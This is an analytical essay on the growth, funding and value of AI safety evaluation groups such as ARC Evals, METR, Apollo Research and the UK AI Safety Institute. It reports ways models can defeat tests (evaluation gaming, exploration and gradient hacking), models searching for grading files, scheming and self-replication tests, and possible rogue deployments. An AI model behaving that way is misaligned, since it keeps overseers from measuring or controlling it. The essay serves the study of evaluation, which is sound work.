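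techUK's *First Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* lists nine outside partners, and ARC Evals is the only one from the new wave of evaluators. Others, such as RAND, the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits and the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific, had existed for years. The government could buy existing expertise for tests of hacking and biological weapons, but not as easily for tests of whether a model could operate on its own or would deceive.

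It remains to ask whether the newcomers' tests could replace independent ones. Shevlane and colleagues thought nothing could substitute for a developer's own tests, because its staff know the model best and can examine it most deeply. They also wanted independent auditors to judge whether a model was safe to release, and they described the supply of such auditors as under-developed. A year later, Convergence Analysis still saw a shortage. It judged that nearly all the meaningful research on safety evaluation was private work inside leading companies, which have an obvious conflict of interest. It called METR "arguably" the only reputable third party, apart from groups that test alignment. Convergence was campaigning for more third-party evaluation, and its doubts about governments now look too strong, since the British institute had hired more than 30 technical researchers by its fourth report.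 Its point about companies is harder to dismiss. It cited a 2023 survey in which 98% of experts agreed that leading AI companies should adopt measures such as dangerous-capability evaluations and third-party audits, so expert support had existed for some time without producing many auditors.

This argument refutes only the claim that nobody else was going to do the work soon. That claim is plainly wrong for a group that started after September 2023, and it was already doubtful for Apollo. ARC Evals still has a lead of about a year. The lead did not avert any disaster, because GPT-4 could not replicate itself, but it gave companies and officials a working example to copy. The argument does not show that the total effort was large enough. If anything, a government that redirects a £100 million program toward testing has concluded that there was too little of it.

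### The shortage of methods

The skeptic's last argument is that if nobody knows how to tell a safe model from one that is pretending to be safe, more groups will produce more unreliable verdicts. Evan Hubinger, the researcher who later gave Apollo $100,000, made the best-known version of this argument in two 2023 essays, though he did not conclude that new groups were useless.

*Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (Hubinger, 2023), published in March soon after GPT-4's release, welcomed the growing interest in evaluations and approved of ARC's replication test as a way to measure abilities. Hubinger objected to using the same approach to check whether a model is aligned. He argued that checking for deception could be harder than preventing it, because a tester faces a capable opponent that is trying not to be caught, while a developer who prevents deception from arising may never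 face that opponent. He worried that society might settle on outside auditors who only watch a model's behavior, and that passing their tests would come to mean "safe". It might then become almost impossible to get companies to put real effort into making sure their models were not deceptive.

If he was right, another evaluator of that sort could do harm as well as waste money. *Improving the safety of AI evals* raised a related worry that people might take fewer precautions with a model because it was certified. In 2023 this was still only a risk, since both ARC Evals and OpenAI had stressed how preliminary their results were.

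Hubinger proposed to test the developer instead. A company would have to show that it understood what sort of model it had trained and why the model had turned out that way, and the standard would rise as ordinary capability tests showed the model becoming more powerful. He did not want to prescribe any one way of gaining that understanding, such as studying the model's internal workings. But he could not say how a company would prove it, and he found faults in each of the existing techniques he considered:

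- In causal scrubbing, researchers explain which parts of a model produce a behavior, then check whether the behavior survives when they disturb the other parts. Someone could pass by claiming that every part matters.
- In an auditing game, researchers try to tell models apart or find a planted flaw. This grades their tools, and a company could have good tools without understanding its own model.
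- A company could predict how its model will behave in new situations. But it could do that by training a similar model and watching it, and it could not rehearse the situations that matter most, such as a model's first real chance to seize power.

In comments under the essay, he tried out a weaker standard that would require a company to explain each failure after it happened. He acknowledged that this would not help if nobody could recover from the first serious failure.

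In *When can we trust model evaluations?* (July 2023), Hubinger considers what must be true of a model for a test result to be meaningful, and sorts tests into four kinds, each with its own weakness.

| What the tester does | Example | How a model could defeat the test | What the test can measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observes the model without training it for the test | Asking whether it wants to avoid shutdown | Recognizes the test and gives whatever answer suits it ("evaluation gaming") | Abilities and tendencies, if the model is not gaming the test |
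| First trains the model on the task by rewarding success | Renting servers and training other models on them | Never tries the action that would earn the reward, so there is nothing to reinforce ("exploration hacking") | Mainly abilities |
| First trains the model on worked examples of the same kind as the test | Questions on biological weapons, some for training and the rest for testing | Reasons in a way that stops the training from changing it ("gradient hacking") | Abilities |
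| Checks whether the developer understands the model | No agreed method | Unknown | Tendencies, if someone finds a method |

Hubinger trusted training on worked examples most. To defeat it, a model would need to understand in detail how training changes its own reasoning, which he thought no model could do until it was well beyond human ability. He trusted plain observation least, and said that most evaluations of the time, including the model-written ones he had worked on at Anthropic, depended on it. A cautious model could assume that every situation is a test until it sees something no tester could fake, such as the easily checked factors of a number too large for any tester to factor.

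The essay makes the skeptic's argument more precise. Evaluators had a good method in principle for testing dangerous abilities: train the model on the task and see how well it does. ARC Evals could not use this method on GPT-4 because it lacked permission. There was no trustworthy method for testing tendencies, because training a model to do something cannot show whether it would have done it unprompted. Shevlane and colleagues had also expected alignment to be the hardest thing to evaluate. Like Barnes, Hubinger thought the problem could wait while models were still too weak to cause a catastrophe.

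In a November 2025 talk, which FAR.AI summarized in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research said that models were increasingly noticing when they were being tested. The rate was 1 to 2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models that had gone through further reinforcement learning. Some models searched for the file containing their grading program. Covert harmful behavior became more common when researchers suppressed this awareness and rarer when they strengthened it. These models were doing what Hubinger had warned about, and good behavior in a test had become weaker evidence of good behavior elsewhere.

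Researchers continued to criticize evaluation methods after the number of groups had grown. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, argued that the prevailing methods were fundamentally inadequate, partly because they report a score without saying how hard the test was. A program that solves 80% of a set of mazes may be good at mazes, or the mazes may be easy. *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that evaluators should state the assumptions behind their conclusions, many of which nobody could yet justify. Grey and Segerie's review of the field, *Safety by Measurement* (2025), found that benchmarks often fail to establish the upper limit of what a model can do. These criticisms show that growth in the number of groups had not solved the problem, though the new groups may still have improved matters, because the models were also becoming harder to test.

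The argument's weakness is that it treats groups and methods as alternatives, when somebody has to invent the methods. Apollo, one of the organizations whose value is in question, contributed to method through its work on test awareness. Hubinger's conduct fits this reading. He helped fund Apollo, whose plans included interpretability, and he allowed that behavioral tests could catch the first example of a deceptive model, which researchers could then study closely.

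His career is better evidence for the skeptic. In episode 39 of the podcast AXRP (2024), he described his team at Anthropic, whose job was to check whether the company's evaluations covered the right dangers and whether its precautions were sufficient. When Anthropic released Claude 3, the team sent its report to the company's board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic. Someone who wanted to improve the methods and could get a job at a leading company may have had more to work with there than at a new nonprofit.

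The argument over methods undermines the inference that one more group would add a lot because the work matters and few people do it, at least for a group that meant to run more behavioral tests of models' tendencies. It doesn't change the headcount or other people's plans. It strengthens the case for a group that could invent a better test, because no company, government or nonprofit in 2023 had a reliable way to tell an honest model from a deceptive one.

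## How many people did the work, and what the counts imply

Nobody kept a register of AI safety evaluators in 2022 or 2023, so the available counts are estimates that researchers made from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. All the counts make the field look small, but they vary, mainly because the researchers defined the field differently. The variation matters to a founder because someone who joins 13 people can usually add far more than someone who joins 63.

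### The annual reviews

The longest series of counts comes from an annual review of technical AI safety research. For each line of research, the review lists some of the people doing it, its funders and its size in full-time equivalents, or FTEs (one FTE is one person's full-time work, or the same amount shared among several people). The first edition, from late 2023, lists 13 FTEs working on capability evaluation at ARC and about 50 elsewhere, including at DeepMind, Apollo Research and a few smaller groups. It draws on public documents and some private correspondence, and includes a warning that it probably contains more than ten mistakes.

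The number of people testing models for danger was probably higher than 63. That total covers only one kind of evaluation. Red teaming had a separate entry with a question mark instead of a staff estimate, although ARC Evals and Apollo appear under both entries. The compilers also described tests and case studies meant to help governments regulate, but gave no figure because they did not count this as technical alignment research. They did not look for secret work, or for work that academics and companies did not present as alignment. OpenAI alone had engaged more than 50 outside experts on GPT-4, though probably few of them full-time.

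Evaluation was not especially short of people compared with other AI safety research. The same edition listed about 80 FTEs, again with a question mark, for the most ambitious kind of interpretability, which tries to reconstruct a model's workings piece by piece. Many other lines of research were much smaller. About ten people at Redwood Research were testing whether safeguards could contain a deliberately misbehaving model, and four people elsewhere were studying how language models behave in groups. The compilers thought, with low confidence, that interpretability probably had a fair share of people by then. They made no such remark about evaluation, but the difference between 63 and 80 FTEs is too small to mean much, because both figures are guesses and Apollo and DeepMind had people in both areas.

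The next edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), gives "100+" FTEs for evaluation and the same for interpretability. Each entry took about an hour to compile. The list of evaluators now included the UK AI Safety Institute, which probably accounts for much of the increase. When the institute's chair joined the government in June 2023, the responsible department had one AI researcher. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers and called itself one of the largest safety evaluation teams in the world. Adding 30 to the 63 counted in late 2023 gives 93, even with no hiring elsewhere.

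By the 2025 edition, a project of Arb Research, evaluation had grown so much that it had its own section with twelve entries. These are some of the estimates:

- more than 100 FTEs each for capability evaluation and red teaming;
- 30 to 80 for deception;
- 30 to 70 for whether models understand their own situation, including whether someone is testing them;
- 30 to 60 for scheming, meaning that a model secretly pursues its own long-term aim while pretending to comply;
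- 10 to 50 for autonomous work on long tasks;
- 10 to 20 for self-replication;
- 1 to 10 for whether models can hide messages in ordinary text.

The lowest estimates for all twelve entries add up to 361, but that is not a count of people, because one person can appear under several entries. Mary Phuong of DeepMind, for example, is named under capability evaluation, situational awareness and scheming. Self-replication was the first ability ARC Evals tested for. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that 10 to 20 people were working on it in 2025, about as many as ARC had in 2023, and lists only three papers on it for the year. The field as a whole had grown much faster than work on self-replication.

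All these figures are rough. For example, the compilers put the ordinary work of training finished models to give better answers at about 1,000 FTEs in 2023, "1000+" in 2024 and more than 500 "in some sense" in 2025. Companies are very unlikely to have halved this work within a year. The rise from 63 to "100+" would be weak evidence of growth on its own, and the British institute's hiring figures are better evidence.

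### A count by organization

In September 2025 another researcher published a count by employer. It lists 70 organizations doing technical AI safety research, with 645 FTEs, 620 of them at organizations that were still active. The researcher found the organizations with an AI search tool, then estimated each one's size from its website, LinkedIn and published work. The three organizations labeled "evals" are METR with 31 people, Apollo with 19 and the British institute with 50, for a total of 100, or about 16% of the FTEs at active organizations.

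The count of 100 people in evaluation matches the "100+" in the annual reviews, but partly by luck, because each organization gets only one label. Palisade Research, with 6 people, is labeled AI security, and Transluce, with 15, is labeled interpretability, although both test models. With these labels, interpretability has 122 people, more than evaluation. Labeling both organizations as evaluation would reverse the order, giving evaluation 121 people and interpretability 107.

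The labels matter even more for the AI companies. All 40 of Anthropic's people are counted under interpretability and OpenAI's 15 under language model safety, although both companies test their own models for danger. Some readers thought the count included too few people at these companies. Others pointed out that it misses people who work on safety outside AI safety organizations, such as at universities.

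The count has a larger problem with dates. The researcher wanted to chart the field's growth since 2010 but had only current sizes, so used each organization's current size for every year since its founding. METR, Apollo and the British institute are all listed as founded in 2023, so the chart shows no evaluators in 2022 and 100 in 2023.

Both figures are wrong. Barnes already had three or four contractors and interns in July 2022, so four or five people were doing the work. They worked at ARC, which is counted from 2021, but as a theory organization with a staff of four, its size in 2025. The evaluators had left by then to form METR, so the count omits them from ARC's earlier years, and METR is not counted until 2023. Moving METR's founding year to 2022 would not help, because the chart would then show 31 people when the team had four or five.

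In an earlier version of the chart, the same researcher assumed that each organization started with one person and grew by equal steps to its current size. The table applies both rules to the three evaluation organizations and compares the results with information from other sources.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current size in every year | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Steady growth from one person | 0 | 3 | about 52 |
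| Other evidence | 4 or 5 at ARC | 13 at ARC and 6 technical staff at Apollo, plus the British government's first recruits | more than 30 technical researchers at the British institute alone |

The steady-growth rule works fairly well for the British institute, which started from almost nothing, but it fails for METR, which had grown inside ARC for more than a year before it became independent. Under the first rule, the newcomers of 2023 seem to have filled an empty field within a year, so anyone who arrived in 2024 seems late. The other evidence suggests that a very small team existed in 2022, that these three groups had perhaps 20 to 30 people at the end of 2023, and that most of the 100 arrived after that.

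### METR's staff in 2026

In November 2026 METR listed 25 technical and 7 operations staff, besides its leaders and policy staff. That is at least 32 people, compared with 31 in the September 2025 count and 13 at ARC in late 2023. Over the three years METR grew by about 24% a year if the 13 were all technical staff, and by about 35% if they included operations staff. Arb Research estimated that the technical AI safety field was growing by about 20% a year, so METR has grown somewhat faster than the field.

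Even a staff list can give a misleading count of the people doing the work. METR said in its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, that it had moved some of its best infrastructure contractors into full-time jobs. This made its staff list longer, but those people had already been doing the work. The problem was greater in 2022, when Barnes's whole team consisted of contractors and interns, and a count based on team pages could easily have missed them all.

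### Money

Funding estimates are rougher than staff estimates. The first annual review estimated 2023 funding for capability evaluation at about $20 million, excluding the new government programs. That is about $317,000 for each of the 63 FTEs, a plausible amount to cover salaries, contractors and computing time. The British government's £100 million was roughly six times as much, although ministers had not set all of it aside for testing.

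The next edition's only figure for 2023 and 2024 together is "Tens of millions?", and it describes the funders as "basically everyone". The 2025 edition did not collect public funding figures. Adding up individual organizations' budgets would not give a reliable total either, because some of them fund each other. The British institute, for example, is one of METR's donors.

In October 2024, more than two years after Barnes's advertisement, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced money for its tests of autonomous agents. METR calls this its first "institutional-scale funding". RAND, which concentrates on misuse, was doing parallel work. If each of the 13 people at ARC had cost the average amount in 2023, they would have used about $4 million of the $20 million, and most of the rest would have gone to people at companies, universities and other nonprofits.

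METR does not accept money from AI companies, but it uses a significant amount of free access to their models, which it would otherwise have to buy. Its budget therefore understates what its work costs.

### What one more person adds

A headcount becomes useful to a founder or funder only with some assumption about how the value of the work grows as people join. A common simple assumption is that each doubling of the staff adds the same amount of value. In mathematical terms, the total value V of the work grows with the logarithm of the number of people N:

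V = k × ln N

Here k stands for how important the field is. When the field has N people, the next person adds about k/N, the slope of this curve. The fourteenth person adds about k/13 and the sixty-fourth about k/63, which is about 21% as much. Once the field has 100 people, the next one adds 13% of what the fourteenth did.

By the same calculation, a new group that brings six technical staff, as Apollo did in 2023, adds k × ln(19/13), or 0.38k, if 13 people are already at work. That is a little more than half the value of doubling the field. If 63 are already at work, the group adds k × ln(69/63), or 0.09k, about an eighth of the value of doubling.

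Both results use the same year and the same review, but the first counts only the people at ARC and the second counts everybody in the entry. That choice changes the estimate of how much the next person adds by a factor of about five, more than any plausible counting error would. Which count is right depends on whether the other 50 people were doing work that could replace ARC's.

Barnes's map of the field suggests that most of the other evaluators' work was not a substitute for ARC's, because they were mostly running tests that took few resources and looked for early signs of danger. If running an automatic benchmark is no substitute at all for trying to get a model to rent a server, N is 13. If half of the others' work could have replaced ARC's, they count as 25 people and N is 38. A founder planning to write another benchmark should use a number close to 63, and a founder planning to test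 for deception could reasonably have used a number below 13.

The logarithm is also only an assumption. Value could grow more steadily, for instance with the square root of the number of people, and then newcomers lose their value more slowly. It could also grow slowly at first and faster once a field has a few people, for several reasons:

- Some tests need several skills at once. A replication test needs somebody to write the scaffolding, somebody who understands servers and security, and somebody to judge how close a failed attempt came. A team without one of these may produce nothing that anyone else can use, so the person who completes it adds more than those who came before.
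- Early groups build tools that later ones use. In May 2024 the British institute released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, for anyone to use. METR has done the same with a platform called Hawk, and at least one government unit is among its users.
- A company or government can more easily ignore a single small team than several that use similar methods, and a researcher is more likely to move into a field that has more than one employer.

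The next table compares the three kinds of growth. Each figure is what one more person adds, as a share of what that person would add to a field of 13. The last column uses the curve V = N²/(N² + 400), where V is the field's value and N is the number of people. The curve rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off, reaching half its maximum at 20 people. The 20 is invented, since nobody has measured the real number.

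| People already at work | Logarithm | Square root | Slow start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (Barnes's team in mid-2022) | 260% | 161% | 69% |
| 13 (ARC in late 2023) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 38 (ARC, with the others counted at half) | 34% | 58% | 28% |
| 63 (the whole entry in late 2023) | 21% | 45% | 8% |
| 100 (the figure for 2024 and 2025) | 13% | 36% | 2% |

The curves give different results for 2022. Under the first two, someone who joined Barnes's team of five added far more than someone who joined the 13 at ARC a year later. Under the curve with a slow start, the later recruit added more. Barnes's search for contractors fits the slow-start curve to some extent, but anyone with more work than staff would have looked for contractors.

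On all three curves, the next person to join contributes less than half as much when there are 63 people as when there are 13. If 63 is the right number for late 2023, and evaluation was no more important then than a year earlier, the best time to join had already passed.

The field's importance also changed. ARC Evals' agents were far from able to survive on their own in 2023. In early 2026, after testing the most capable internal models of four companies, METR concluded that AI agents inside those companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also judged that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. If good testing becomes more valuable as the danger grows, k rises too, and the next person adds more than before only if k grows faster than N. With the logarithm,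 a field that grew from 13 people to 100 would have to become almost eight times as important for the next person to add as much as before. Nobody has measured k, so we can't tell from headcounts alone whether evaluation was more or less neglected in 2026 than in 2023.

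## The case that later entrants added little

Someone can accept that ARC Evals and Apollo Research filled a gap and still think that it closed quickly and that later groups mostly repeated existing work. Testing this view requires knowing the date the gap closed, which its proponents seldom give.

Late 2023 is the earliest plausible date. Britain's taskforce had just become a permanent testing institute, and the annual review counted 63 people working on capability evaluation. But the institute had yet to test an unreleased model, so this date relies more on announcements than on work being done.

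A date in 2024 is easier to defend. By then, the institute was testing models before release, the count had passed 100, and evaluations were receiving a large share of philanthropic funding for technical safety research. Critics had also moved from asking whether anyone was doing the work to asking how good it was.

Open Philanthropy evidently thought the gap remained in early 2025. The call that described capability evaluations as "not on track" was open to people who wanted to found new organizations and typically offered grants of $200,000 to $5 million. However, the call was for progress on particular hard problems, which a funder can want while thinking one more ordinary benchmark is worth very little.

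### Ngo's four criteria

In July 2024 the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo worried that people were running evaluations because something had to be done and an evaluation was something to do. Ngo (2024), in *Twitter thread on AI safety evals*, judged ideas for evaluations on four criteria:

- Testers can measure the thing rigorously. A laboratory can study whether a model finds a flaw in a program, but not what a model will do to the economy, which depends on how people use it. The test should also be simple, because every arbitrary choice gives testers another chance to get the result they hoped for.
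- The test is informative over a wide range of ability. A pass-or-fail threshold such as the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person, matters only around the time that models start to pass. Ngo preferred measures that would register improvements of ten or a hundred times.
- The ability is clearly worrying. Many people fear hacking and deception. Ngo thought that a model's skill at automating AI research worried only those who already expected a catastrophe.
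- The result prompts a useful response. An evaluation should give people an obvious point at which to act together. If nobody knows what the action would be, Ngo thought it was often better to work that out first.

He often saw proposals that failed all four criteria. He named none of them and gave no count, so readers can't check how often this happened. He presented the thread as concerns, not as a firm conclusion. One commenter, Daniel_Eth, disputed the third criterion. He thought most people who dismiss AI catastrophe do so because it sounds like science fiction, and that many would start to worry if they saw AI doing AI research.

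Ngo's remark about entry matters most for later founders. Evaluations are unusually easy to start, since one person with a public model can write some questions and publish a score. But building a good one is scientific research, and Ngo expected quality to be "heavy-tailed", with a few evaluations worth far more than the rest. The number of groups could therefore rise quickly while the number of good evaluations barely changed.

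Uneven quality is also an argument for more entrants. Suppose the share of evaluations better than some level q falls as 1/q², a common way to model very uneven quantities. The quality of the best of n evaluations then grows roughly with the square root of n, so four times as many evaluations would produce a best one about twice as good. Someone who needs only the best test benefits from more entrants even if most of them add nothing. This argument holds only if newcomers are as likely as earlier groups to produce something excellent, and easy entry is a reason to doubt that. Ngo himself told a reader that he still favored funding talented people to work on evaluations but wanted to change how they went about it.

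RepliBench, which Black, Stickland and colleagues built at the British institute, does well on these criteria. It divides self-replication into four parts: obtaining resources, stealing a copy of a model's weights, running the copy on other computers, and keeping it running for a long time. It then breaks these parts into 86 concrete tasks. None of the five models tested posed a credible threat, but they succeeded at many of the components and were improving rapidly. The institute reports that success on its self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

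Some research on scheming is weaker. Mayne's *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality* discusses a critique by the British institute, which recommended that researchers stop relying on anecdotes, include control conditions, define what they are testing and avoid exaggeration. Suppose a tester tells a model to reach its goal at any cost, lets it find a memo about its own replacement, and publishes a transcript in which it copies itself to another server. Without a second run that has the memo but not the instruction, nobody can tell whether the model was scheming or following the instruction. Researchers disagree about how many published studies have this fault.

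| Criterion | RepliBench | A scheming test with no control |
|---|---|---|
| Rigorous | Mostly. The tasks are concrete, but choosing 86 of them involves many decisions | No. Obedience would produce the same transcript |
| Informative over a wide range | Yes, so far. A yes-or-no test of full replication would have missed most of the rise from 5% to 60%, though scores cannot go above 100% | No. One transcript shows only that the behavior is possible |
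| Clearly worrying | Yes | Yes |
| Prompts a response | Partly. The government learns the trend, but no score obliges anyone to act | Hardly. A developer can reply that the tester asked for the behavior |

Even the weak test meets one criterion, so a proposal that failed all four would have to be very poor.

### Why new groups might drift to old subjects

New groups could add little even with capable founders. An argument for this appeared in reply to Catalyze Impact's *AI Safety Research Organization Incubation Program*, a call for potential founders of AI safety organizations. The program was to begin in the second quarter of 2024 and help founders find partners, mentors and funders. Catalyze Impact believed the field had too few organizations.

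In its answer, Catalyze Impact identifies the person who wrote the reply only as "Joe". He is very probably Joe Collman, who also commented on Ngo's thread and has the same unusual habit of putting whole phrases in square brackets. He agreed that a great world would have many more AI safety organizations, but he was less sure that the world would be better if many new ones started, or that a program to encourage them would help.

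Joe expected that a new group would, by default, work on something "not-particularly-neglected", because the available jobs and people's skills had shaped the existing field and would influence new founders too. A founder hires from people trained in the popular subjects and applies to funders who judge proposals by familiar measures. He thought that making it easier to found any kind of organization would barely change this. He compared it to lowering every branch of a fruit tree a little, after which people would still pick the lowest fruit first.

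Joe thought direction mattered more than efficiency, because one organization can be a hundred times as valuable as another, and some can do net harm. A group can start on a crowded subject and move to another, but he thought few do unless they planned to from the start. He wanted incubators to concentrate on the opportunities that are hardest to reach, for instance by helping people whose ideas are hard to explain to funders. He still thought the program was a good idea.

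The reply was about AI safety in general, but by 2024 evaluation had the features he thought would attract founders, including jobs, money and a method people could learn quickly. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, adds that evaluators are under pressure to produce dramatic results about what models can do. A dangerous behavior makes almost as good a headline if the model does it 1% of the time as 50%, so careful work on how often it happens gets little attention. Developers can also benefit from alarming results, since a dangerous model sounds powerful.

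Joe gave no examples of groups that had drifted this way, and some newcomers do not fit his prediction. Transluce set out to build tools for other evaluators, and AVERI works on auditing standards. Published research is a better test.

### Checking for duplication

*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists 183 papers under its 12 evaluation headings. About half are on red teaming (57) or capability evaluation (34). Only six are about weapons of mass destruction, and three are about self-replication. These figures are rough, and the real total may be lower because one paper can fit several headings. According to the review's introduction, the compilers spent only about two hours on each entry. A reader from the company AE Studio found invented titles in the entry on AE Studio's work, which is in another part of the review.

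Self-replication is a good test case because ARC Evals' early tests give a clear starting point. Its tasks, from setting up a Bitcoin wallet to restarting after a crash, touch all of RepliBench's four parts except weight theft. The 2025 study in which AI systems copied themselves to another machine covers two of the four. OpenAI had its own replication tests by 2024. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) covers self-replication as one of five dangers.

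At least five teams have therefore tested this ability. Their tests overlap a good deal, though some of the later ones also differed in some way. The 2026 report added a scenario in which resources are scarce. UK AISI justified RepliBench by arguing that earlier tests had covered only some aspects, such as moving weights between machines or starting a simple successor agent, and that a fuller set would give a better picture of the risk. Some of the overlap was probably worth having.

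Most of the tests that developers and governments are known to use in this area are ones they wrote themselves, like OpenAI's. The British institute tracks its own scores over time, and a former staff member has said that teams there normally kept sets of tests and ran them on models before release. A newcomer with a sixth test of self-replication would have had trouble finding anyone to use it, unless it measured something the others did not.

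Developers make more use of outsiders' tests in biology. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examined developers' published model reports and found that automatically graded question sets made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The three most common sets were publicly described, and one was the Virology Capabilities Test from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* explains that 57 expert virologists helped write the test's 322 questions on practical laboratory work, and that several leading models did better than most human experts. SecureBio contributed a test that developers wanted and could not easily have written alone, but once the same few sets are in common use, another on the same subject adds much less.

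*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) covers 210 benchmarks from the wider field, with "safety" broad enough to include privacy and ethics. Of these, 66% did not explicitly specify the risk they were meant to uncover. In 79%, the main or only measure was the proportion of yes-or-no outcomes, which by itself counts a trivial failure the same as a disastrous one. After the researchers had classified 160 benchmarks, they found no substantively new patterns in further batches of 10 to 15. This suggests that newer benchmarks used much the same methods, though benchmarks that share a method can still test different dangers.

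*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compared how four benchmarks ranked models and found that they agreed no better than chance. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.10. The benchmarks therefore do not appear to be copies of one another. They may be measuring different things, or some may be measuring very little, and someone choosing a safe model cannot easily tell which. The same study found that 24 of 40 benchmarks scored safety without scoring whether the agent did its job, so an agent that refuses every task could look safe.

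*AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of 195 benchmarks, raises a complaint separate from duplication. It concludes that the field still lacks a shared way to describe its measurements and a settled practice for maintaining them. A new entrant in 2026 could add a lot by sorting out the existing tests but very little by writing another.

### The cost to other research

Weak evaluations also use money that could fund other safety work. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, an October 2024 online post based on Open Philanthropy's grants database, counted $28 million in technical AI safety grants that year. Evaluations and benchmarks received 68% of it, or about $19 million, mostly through a single call for benchmark proposals. Grants for other technical safety work fell 83% in two years, from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023 and a projected $10.8 million in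 2024.

The count took a few hours, and most grants were classified by name alone, so it certainly contains errors. The author worried that the money would buy a good understanding of when dangerous systems emerge without preventing anyone from building them.

Even if every figure is right, evaluations cannot account for the whole fall in funding for other research. If the other grants would have reached $10.8 million by the end of the year, the same projection gives about $23 million for evaluations. Moving all of that money to other research would have raised its funding to about $34 million, a little over half its 2022 level. Evaluations therefore displaced at most 45% of the money that other research lost.

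The next year Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* covered five areas, including attacks on models, the transparency of their inner workings and theoretical grounds for trusting them. One safety researcher still regretted how little of it was about building systems that do what their developers intend. He acknowledged that such work is harder for universities and nonprofits, because it needs models close to the best available and a lot of computing power. The people who received money for evaluations may not have had an equally good use for some of it.

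Bad evaluations can also misdirect work outside evaluation. Mayne sees evaluations as a way to decide which dangers deserve researchers and grants, so a test that exaggerates scheming takes resources from other problems. The usual defense of such tests is that frightening demonstrations bring new money and people into the field, and Mayne thought this gain probably outweighed the distortion. But he also expected exaggeration to damage the field's credibility, tie the new money to whichever dangers made the best demonstrations, and make progress harder to measure.

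### Hobbhahn's case for more organizations

Marius Hobbhahn answered part of this case before most critics made it. In September 2023, a few months after he helped found Apollo Research, he argued in *There should be more AI safety orgs* (Hobbhahn, 2023) that the field was wasting capable people, though he admitted he was biased. Apollo was hiring at the time, and he thought its applicants alone could staff a handful of new organizations.

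He guessed that the field had between 2 and 20 times as many suitable people as positions. The lower figure was for people who could do useful work within a month, and the higher one was for those who could within six months with decent supervision. He had no formal method and relied on applications to Apollo and conversations with others who were hiring. If he was right, a new group took little away from the rest of the field, because many of its staff would otherwise have done no safety work, and they could look for positions elsewhere if it failed.

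Hobbhahn also thought existing groups could not grow fast enough. He estimated that 100 to 500 people worked full-time on alignment and wanted that number to grow tenfold every two years, but he thought a handful of existing organizations might manage tenfold growth in four years.

He had heard the argument that a few exceptional people do most of the valuable work, so the rest hardly matter. He replied that nobody can reliably identify those people in advance, and that the argument could justify stopping at any size, 500 people or 10,000. This is a fair answer to Ngo's point about uneven quality, but it is a case for hiring more people in general, not for hiring them to write evaluations.

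Hobbhahn's advice to founders is easier to criticize. He thought a new group could spend its first year or so repeating other people's work, extending it, or taking on projects that established groups had no time for, and develop its own ideas later. Joe quoted this passage in his reply to Catalyze Impact and objected that it left out the option of using the time to understand the problem better and look for new approaches. A group with six months of funding cannot risk that, since it may close if the new approach fails, and Joe suggested that two years of guaranteed money was a more realistic minimum. Without that funding, Hobbhahn's advice leads new groups into subjects that others already cover.

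The essay drew several objections from people who knew the field's funding and management:

- Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy wrote that new organizations, especially those with young and inexperienced founders, often brought complications that academic grants did not. She set a higher bar for funding someone to start one than for funding the same person to retrain.
- Thomas Kwa thought that money was the bottleneck, since two established nonprofits were hiring little or not at all for lack of it. He later added that the value of such groups was too uncertain to be sure. Vaidehi Agarwalla replied that a group's inability to hire proves a shortage of money only if its work is good enough to deserve more.
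- Ben West suspected that most people able to found an organization would do more good as managers in an existing one. Hobbhahn replied that they could usually build a team faster on their own, and that some had research plans that no existing group shared. West pointed out that organizations tend to grow in proportion to their size, so a large one normally adds more people than a small one.
- On LessWrong, a reader of *There should be more AI safety orgs* asked why some of the jobs paid so well if there were so many qualified applicants. Another feared that more independent groups would mean more leaks of dangerous information and more accidental contributions to AI progress.

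Cotra also wrote that she was the only person at Open Philanthropy who worked mainly on technical safety grants, and that she had no team yet. She had held off on open calls because she could not have kept up with the applications. This lack of staff may explain the appeal of a single large call for benchmarks and part of the later fall in other grants.

Other readers supported Hobbhahn from experience. One had led a machine learning team and spent about a year and a half on independent alignment research while many safety organizations turned down his applications. He later added that the essay had connected him with a good job. Another had thought it better to expand existing groups than to start new ones, but changed his mind after asking people at several of them why they did not hire more. He learned that large groups were harder to manage and slower to change direction than he had assumed.

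METR's later growth supports Hobbhahn's point about speed. He thought existing organizations could grow tenfold in four years, which would have taken the 13 people at ARC in late 2023 to about 73 by late 2026. METR, one of the best-known groups, grew more slowly and listed at least 32 people at that point.

The evidence on applicants is more disputed. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd (2025) reported figures from MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers that he helps run. Applications were growing 1.8-fold a year, while the number of trained people in research posts was growing only 1.25-fold. If both rates held for three years, the number of applicants per filled post would triple. MATS's acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025.

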